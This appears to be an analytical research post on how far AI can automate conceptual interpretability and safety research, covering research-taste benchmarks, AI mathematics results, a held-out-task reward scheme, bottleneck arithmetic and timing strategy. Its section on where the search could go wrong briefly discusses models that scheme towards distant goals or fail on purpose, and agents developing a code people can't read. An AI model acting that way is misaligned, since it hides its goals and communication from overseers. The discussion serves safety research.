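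In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that the researchers called strong. The team then kept the 92 pairs in which a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%.

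The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, up from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both are among the strongest models on other tasks. The margin of error is about ten points for each model, so their ranking is unreliable.

Baig and colleagues found that models did poorly partly because they paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap therefore looks like an ordinary fault that developers could fix with training.

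The test also shows that human taste is a weak standard. The researchers barely agreed until they had talked to each other, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed. A model that matched the majority perfectly would have learned what safety researchers like, including their shared mistakes. Since Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, the test may contain few ideas that would change a field's basic concepts.

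Training on such tests may not help much either. In the forum version of *TASTE*, a team member argues that if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over well to others, models would probably be much stronger already. Having many such benchmarks might make it easier to find training methods that generalise.

Anthropic still expects research taste to improve. It suggests that taste could be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny. The next-step results support this for tactical taste, but there is no comparable trend for strategic taste, only a few scores from tests with questionable standards.

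Anthropic also argues that research taste may matter less than people think. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. This makes the problem worse for interpretability. If AI can build stronger models by trial and error, but explaining them takes new concepts, automation will speed up building models before it speeds up explaining them.

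### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence from another field that AI can do work once thought to need exceptional insight. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced 722 manuscripts, forming 372 families of related results, in an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

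OpenAI published nothing from the model on over four fifths of the problems, even if every manuscript answered a separate problem. Still, the claims concern some of the best-known questions in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said the result on the Riemann hypothesis would earn a person an "instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

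Many of these claims still need checking. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and that OpenAI has already retracted or corrected several papers. The table draws on International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* for the October release and on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* for the other claims.

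| Claim | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, solution of the free group factor problem, and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians had not confirmed them at the time of release |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, though its leader thinks the code does contain a solution |
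| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (late October) | OpenAI published the output, and experts have begun to study it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (late October) | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it |

If most of the results hold up, they would show that AI can find long, difficult arguments once somebody has stated the problem. Whether AI can also supply new concepts is a separate question, because mathematicians advance their subject partly by inventing definitions and theories that change which problems people can state.

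In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that proofs suit AI particularly well because experts agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can check one without any experiment, and there is plenty of good data to learn from. He considers AI's performance inadequate on tasks that are subjective or have scarce data, even within mathematics. He regards problem solving as a proxy for the field's more valuable long-term goals, and he says the proxy has stopped working now that proofs are abundant.

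Henry Cohn goes further in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), arguing that people can't separate answers from understanding. Without the right understanding, they can't work out what they need to know, so they can't pose the next useful problem. Some of OpenAI's papers do little to provide that understanding. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Tom's Hardware also reports criticism that these solutions have not produced new fields of mathematical understanding.

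That criticism is weaker evidence than it seems. Mathematicians had had the papers for only about a week, and an unreadable paper might still contain a useful concept that nobody has extracted yet. OpenAI had also posed problems to its model, and a system asked for proofs will mostly return proofs rather than new concepts. An earlier result suggests that some AI-generated proofs can lead to new ideas. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, released in May, has already inspired further work. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't specify whether people or AI had the later ideas.

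The results suggest that AI could do part of the conceptual work in interpretability early. After Elhage and colleagues defined their toy model, Tom McGrath solved its simplest case exactly. A model that can prove open conjectures could probably do the same within minutes, then work through many variations. It would have had much less to guide it in the earlier step of suspecting that polysemantic neurons are related to sparse features and a shortage of dimensions. AI may therefore speed up the development of theories from existing concepts long before it can find such concepts itself.

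Tao expected a similar division of labour in mathematics, with large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this in June, four months before OpenAI's release, and what he called technical work then may have included steps that people would have considered creative a year earlier.

### A score that doesn't name the units

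Interpretability would be much easier to automate if it had something like a proof checker. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes one, and its proposal is the most developed argument against the view that AI systems will be late to new concepts. The checker would reward any method that makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, whatever units of analysis the method uses. A search could then reach a new paradigm without a theory of what explanations should look like.

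The post writes the reward as:

R = Eₜ[Rₜ(Eₓ[I(x, t, v)])]

I is the interpretability method, t a prediction task and x one example from it. E stands for an average, and v is everything the method has extracted from the model in advance. The procedure has five steps:

1. A research agent invents a method and applies it once to the model. It saves the result, v, which might be a dictionary of features or something that nobody has thought of. The computation for this step is free.
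2. A second agent attempts each held-out task without the method, and the system records its performance and the computation it used.
3. The second agent attempts the same tasks again with the method and v.
4. The reward for each task, Rₜ, rises with the improvement in performance and with the computation saved.
5. The research agent receives the average reward over all the tasks, and training adjusts its weights so that it invents better methods.

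In one possible task, the second agent gets a prompt containing several worked examples and has to say how much each one contributed to the model's success. Researchers can find the exact answer by brute force, running the model with every possible selection of examples (1,024 selections for ten examples). A method that showed how the model uses the examples might need only a few runs. Brute force takes a lot of compute, but researchers need to do it only once and can then use the answer to score any number of methods.

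A good task is hard to predict from behaviour alone, easy to check, and easier for someone who understands the model's internals. The post argues that people don't have to verify these properties for each task, because a task that is easy to predict from behaviour, or that internals don't help with, only slows the search, and the system can automatically drop tasks it can't check. About 25 tasks should be enough, divided into training, validation and test sets.

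Averaging over held-out tasks is meant to favour general understanding. The following example uses ten tasks and invented numbers. The reward is one point for each percentage point of accuracy gained and one point for each 10% of computation saved.

| Method | Effect | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Readable map of the model's features | Gains 4 points and saves 50% on every task | 9 |
| Trick for a single task | Gains 30 points and saves 60% on one task, with no effect on the other nine | 3.6 |
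| Unreadable network that answers questions about the model | Gains 6 points and saves 60% on every task | 12 |

If this worked, it would remove several of the reasons for delay. Researchers would have a score within hours or days, and every attempted method would be a training example. It would also address Lee's objection, because the research agent's weights would change as it learned from its experiments.

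An alternative is to score explanations by length and choose the shortest one that accounts for the model's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is working on a measure of this kind. The post argues for held-out tasks instead because they don't require a theoretical breakthrough first. But it acknowledges that the weight given to saved computation might need precise tuning, which could take too many resources to do by experiment.

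### Where the search could go wrong

The choice of tasks limits what the search can find. According to the post, a method developed this way should help distinguish a model that fails on purpose from one that fails by accident, because this probably depends on the same internal structures as predicting the model's best performance. The post casts doubt on whether the method would detect a model that schemes towards a distant goal. If all the tasks use short inputs and the goal matters only over a period ten times longer, nothing in the tasks would steer the search towards the structures that represent the goal. To avoid this, the people who choose the tasks would need some idea of what is missing, which is the judgement the proposal was supposed to replace.

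The search could also overfit. If a language model judges the answers, the search may fit the judge's biases, so the post rules out such judges during training. This excludes some of the most important safety tasks, such as finding situations in which a model behaves badly, because someone has to judge what counts as bad. In the post's outline, the research agent never sees the held-out tasks, but it is trained on its rewards from them, so after thousands of rounds its methods could fit those particular tasks anyway. A separate test set would reveal this, but only the first few times people used it to choose between methods.

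A commenter on the post points out that the second agent stays the same while the first one learns, so it is unclear how the second could use a completely new kind of explanation. An agent that knows the current literature could make good use of a list of features but might not understand a better, unfamiliar structure, in which case the search would discard that structure. Letting the second agent learn too, or having each method include instructions for using it, would address this, but either change would make it easier for the two agents to develop a code that people can't read.

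The hardest problem is that a method can earn the reward without explaining anything to people, like the unreadable network in the table. The nonlinear network that read the Othello board would have earned nearly the full reward, and the discovery of "mine" and "my opponent's" would have added only a small saving. The post also gives a 15% chance that methods that ignore the model's internals will beat interpretability on every reward tried. A bonus for short explanations might help, but it would bring back the theoretical problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

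The post also assumes that the research agent is roughly as good as a scientist at a leading AI company on well-defined, month-long tasks. It therefore offers a reason to think that agents with strong ordinary research skills could find a new paradigm without any special talent for concepts, but it doesn't show that today's agents could. That reason applies only to interpretability, since the post says that problems such as defining power-seeking have no known measure to optimise. Even in interpretability, people would have to study the winning method to understand it, which the post says could take more than a year.

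## How much delay concepts could cause, and which work to do first

Suppose agents find a new interpretability method in a week, and people then need a year to understand it. If the agents were ten times faster, people would understand it only about six days sooner. The delay therefore depends on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up and how long people must keep doing that part themselves.

### The bottleneck formula

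Let a be the share of a project's calendar time that AI can take over, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose a research programme would take people 120 months, and agents have s = 20. If a = 0.8, the agents reduce 96 months of work to 4.8, but the other 24 months remain, so the programme takes 28.8 months, a speed-up of about 4.2. If a = 0.5, it takes 63 months, a speed-up of only about 1.9.

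Quick experiments might also shorten the conceptual part, because someone who can test an idea in an afternoon doesn't need to spend weeks deciding whether to test it. The last column of the table shows the result if everything AI can't take over is conceptual work and quick experiments halve the time it takes.

| a | Speed-up at s = 20 | Limit with infinitely fast agents | Speed-up at s = 20 if the conceptual part halves |
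|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 20 | 13.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.6 |

At a = 0.5, halving the conceptual part saves 30 of the 63 months, while doubling the agents' speed saves 1.5.

Safety depends on how far explanations fall behind the models they are meant to explain. Suppose that building a new generation of models and explaining it would each take people five years, and that both projects start together. If a is 0.95 for building and 0.5 for explaining, agents with s = 20 cut building to about 6 months and explaining to about 32, so the explanation is finished more than two years after the models.

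### What would show how much AI can take over

No one has measured a for interpretability. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to pass certain engineering tests might automate half of their working hours. They also said that high-level planning and conceptual thinking take relatively little time but are crucial to a project.

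Putting that half into the formula would be a mistake, because the interviews covered AI research in general and working hours differ from calendar time. Years may pass before anyone in a field has an idea, even if writing it down takes only an hour.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, and its findings allow a rough estimate of a for AI development as a whole. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. With s = 12 and a speed-up of 1.9, the formula gives a = 0.52. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3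 to 3, which would put a between 0.25 and 0.73.

This estimate is fragile because staff rated their own productivity in informal polls, and METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The part that didn't speed up may also be time spent waiting for training runs rather than ideas. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, which counts against a long conceptual delay in building models. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

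Interpretability teams could measure a by keeping a dated log of what each project is waiting for, whether code, computation, a decision or an idea. They could also assign similar projects at random to people with and without agents, and compare how long the projects take. The logs would have to include abandoned projects and the gaps between projects, because the result depends heavily on when timing starts.

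The estimated speed-up depends heavily on when you start counting, as superposition shows. The toy models appeared 30 months after the interpretation of the car circuit. Suppose the project itself took six months (an invented figure) and AI could have done all of it. Then a, the share of the time spent on work AI could do, was 0.2 over the whole period, and agents that did this work 20 times faster (s = 20) would have given an overall speed-up of 1.2. Someone who starts counting when Olah suggested the toy model might instead estimate a at 0.9 and the speed-up at 6.9.

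The value of *a* also depends on the goal. It could be high if the task-based safety work that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now favour turns out to be enough, because that work needs fewer new concepts.

### When AI might do the conceptual part

The formula treats a as fixed, but a rises as AI learns to do more. The held-out-task proposal's forecast of 2027 to 2030 assumes that AI needs a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours to develop new paradigms and that horizons double every 100 to 250 days.

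METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 4.4 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours takes 9.1. Counting from April 2025, when METR added o3 to its chart, the fastest combination of assumptions gives July 2026 and the slowest gives mid-2031. The forecast's range lies between these dates.

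Later measurements bring the dates forward. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". If horizons double every four months, the time needed to reach a horizon of H hours is:

months = 4 × log₂(H / 16)

This gives 5.3 months for 40 hours and 23.9 months for 1,000 hours, or August 2026 to March 2028.

The first of those dates has passed, and the threshold may have been reached. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 1,000 would take about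 17 months, which again points to the first half of 2028.

The same update is a reason not to equate a 40-hour horizon with the ability to form concepts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make the early end of the forecast's range look unlikely, but they don't refute the forecast, since new paradigms may need a horizon nearer 1,000 hours.

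### Why the calculation may mislead

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that tracked these measurements before the November update, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite used for Mythos Preview had few hard tasks. When METR (2026) introduced it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

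An error in the starting value shifts the dates relatively little. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. A 30% cut would add only two months to the calculation above.

The kind of task matters much more. METR (2026) reported in a January note that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. If the horizon for conceptual work is 50 times shorter than the headline figure, reaching the same threshold would take another 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years. The range would then be mid-2028 to early 2030.

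We have good reason to expect some gap of this kind, because METR designed the tasks in that suite to have clear criteria that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter than the extrapolated ones. At 80% reliability, he writes, they also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

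The time a task takes may be the wrong measure of conceptual work. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated, because many people could divide them up. Some of the thousands of hours that Olah's team spent on individual neurons may have been divisible in the same way. Cammarata's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron took him seconds, so judged by length it would be one of the easiest tasks in any suite.

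Another way to estimate the delay is to compare fields. David Demitri Africa tentatively suggests that AI may automate well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. Finding a new ontology isn't well scoped, so automating it could take longer.

AI can already do much of the routine analysis. If AI does the conceptual part once it passes one of these thresholds, the delay from now could be from zero to a little over three years. It would be longer if horizons grow more slowly than they have recently, or if forming concepts requires an ability that longer tasks don't.

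### The case for leaving the engineering until later

Front-loading means doing the human conceptual work now and leaving automatable work until AI can do it quickly. In the example with a = 0.8, if people finish half of the 24 months of conceptual work before capable agents arrive, the remaining work takes 16.8 months instead of 28.8.

In early 2025, an AI safety researcher argued for postponing engineering-heavy projects, because coding had become much faster while idea generation had improved more slowly. The researcher suggested that people assume coding time halves every year and, before starting a large project, explain why it has to happen now and not in two years, when the coding would take a quarter of the time.

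The argument borrows from space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025. If a project needs D months of engineering today and a team waits w months before starting, it finishes after:

w + D × 2^(−w/12) months

A project that needs 48 months of engineering finishes in month 36 if the team waits a year before starting. If the project needs 12 months of engineering, the same wait delays the finish from month 12 to month 18. Under these assumptions, a wait of any length brings the result forward only if the project needs more than about 17 months of engineering.

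Unlike a probe, a research team can also adopt better tools halfway through. For most projects, waiting therefore saves labour but not time, so it makes sense only if people have something better to do in the meantime.

The researcher judged that about half of the papers they had worked on in 2024 were mistimed. One described a competition in attacking language models, which had required a lot of software and tested models that were soon out of date. A paper on a single direction in the activations that controls whether a model refuses a request seemed well timed, because other teams built on it. The criteria for starting work early included whether it would unblock other researchers, introduce a research agenda or build lasting skills, all of which favour conceptual work.

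### Ord's reasons for working early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued more generally that people are "nearsighted" about dangers. They know less about a danger's form the further off it is, so early work on a specific solution may address the wrong problem. Others may also do the work anyway, or later tools may make it easier. He thought it plausible that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

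Other kinds of work help more the earlier they happen, including correcting a field's direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people. Ord thought such work might be worth ten times as much early on. He also considered "serial depth", which means that some work has to be done in stages, each building on the last, so adding people later can't fully make up for a late start. He was least certain about this reason for starting early.

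In interpretability, this favours postponing the complete analysis of any particular model, because a newer one will soon replace it. Researchers should decide early what an explanation should achieve, because that corrects the direction of later work. The field's history also shows serial depth, since attribution graphs needed transcoders, which grew out of sparse autoencoders, which depended on the idea of superposition.

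But Ord wrote when surveys put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. If it may arrive within a few years, people can see the problem more clearly, and new recruits have less time to do enough work to justify their training. Both changes strengthen the case for direct research now.

### What people could do now

AI Prospects' *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* describes how the main question becomes what to build first once implementation is easy. For interpretability, the best place to start is probably a definition of what counts as an explanation, because it gives agents something to work towards.

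Such a definition would state which predictions an explanation must get right, on which inputs, and how much of the network it may leave out. Causal abstraction is a partial example, because a program can use it to test any proposed algorithm. Sutter's team found a loophole in it, and people can look for similar ones before agents exploit them on a large scale.

Definitions also need tests. Researchers could build more models with known answers, like the small transformers trained to follow known programs, and gradually make them larger and less artificial. They would also need tasks on ordinary models, because success on the small transformers was a poor guide to success on a real circuit. Some tests should stay hidden from method developers, with a limit on how often anyone may use them.

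Failed attempts are easily lost, though recording them takes little work. Anthropic published why its attempt to build networks without superposition failed, so an agent can learn from that. A useful record would include what the researchers expected, what happened and why they stopped. With enough such records, people could estimate how often a promising concept fails, which they can't do from the famous successes alone.

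People also need training to judge what agents produce. The safety researchers in the study by Baig's team barely agreed before they talked to each other, so even experienced people have much to learn. A group could practise by rating proposals, carrying out a random sample of them and comparing the results with the ratings. This takes months or years, so it can't be done at short notice when the agents arrive.

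### Objections to front-loading

The objection best supported by the field's history is that concepts come from hands-on work, as they did for Olah's team and Lindsey's group. Researchers who stop experimenting in order to think may run out of new observations to think about.

Front-loading can allow for this if researchers run experiments to learn from them rather than to complete an analysis. Someone might study 50 neurons closely and leave the other 300,000 to agents. But it is hard to know beforehand how many to study closely, and an agent's summaries may omit the detail that would have prompted a new idea.

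Early theory may also be wasted. A theory of how features split would lose most of its value if features turned out to be the wrong unit. Tests that don't assume a particular unit, such as predicting how a model will respond to an edited prompt, are safer because they would remain useful whatever the right unit turned out to be.

AI may soon do both parts. Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 455* that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development is in place. He adds that if scaling trends continue, people should prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new research paths. If that happens in early 2028, concepts that people develop now will have been used for little more than a year.

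METR's evaluation-design test is directly relevant to this objection, because designing good tests is one of the main jobs people would do under front-loading. In November 2026, models could not yet design evaluations well enough to satisfy METR's staff. The test concerned evaluations of AI systems in general, and one lab's staff judged the results, but it suggests that human work on tests still has some value.

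The value of present safety work depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* disputes the claim that most of this work is marginal because AI will later do the bulk of it. If the contributions add up, 5 units of human work hardly matter next to 95 units from AI, but if AI multiplies what people supply, doubling the human part doubles the total. A good definition of an explanation is closer to the multiplicative case because AI agents would use it in every later experiment, though the errors in a bad definition would be multiplied in the same way.

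### The case for automating now

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn argues that using AI for safety research should already be a priority. He distinguishes automating a pipeline, where AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from automating research, where AI also supplies the ideas. He thinks many pipelines are ready to be automated but is much more sceptical about automating research.

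A good pipeline lets people plug in a new model and benefit on the day it comes out. An interpretability pipeline might label features, combine them into circuits and check the labels for errors. Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer. Faster thinking also can't shorten part of the preparation, because organisations are slow to change their habits and have to agree to set aside computing power.

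*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests postponing research-heavy projects until agents can carry out detailed plans, but building the infrastructure for automated safety research early. It quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls quite optimistic, for a year in which AI speeds work up threefold followed by a year in which it speeds work up tenfold. He thinks integration delays and other difficulties might remove half the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of research. On these numbers, removing part of the delay could add years' worth of research, which is a strong argument for practising early.

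In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then using a great deal of it to help automate conceptual research safely. Early automation would thus help produce the concepts, whereas front-loading relies on people to supply them first. Carlsmith's plan could fail in interpretability if agents produce many results within an ontology that turns out to be wrong.

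The two sides agree more than it may seem, and an advocate of front-loading could accept all of the following views from Hobbhahn. He describes much of interpretability as solving a hard conceptual question and then quickly automating the rest. He considers a completely new paradigm especially hard to automate, and thinks the main preparation is "extreme clarity on how to evaluate entirely new interpretability approaches". He also recommends that people write down well-defined projects now for agents to carry out later, and that in some fields they spend a meaningful part of their time on this instead of running the projects themselves.

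They disagree mainly about how much effort to put into tools that will soon be out of date. It is reasonable to build a small program that can label features in any model, use it enough to find its faults, and postpone labelling every feature in a current model. If the logs later show that projects are delayed mostly by a lack of code and computation, more people should move to the tools. Better tools will make little difference if the main delay is in deciding what would count as an answer.
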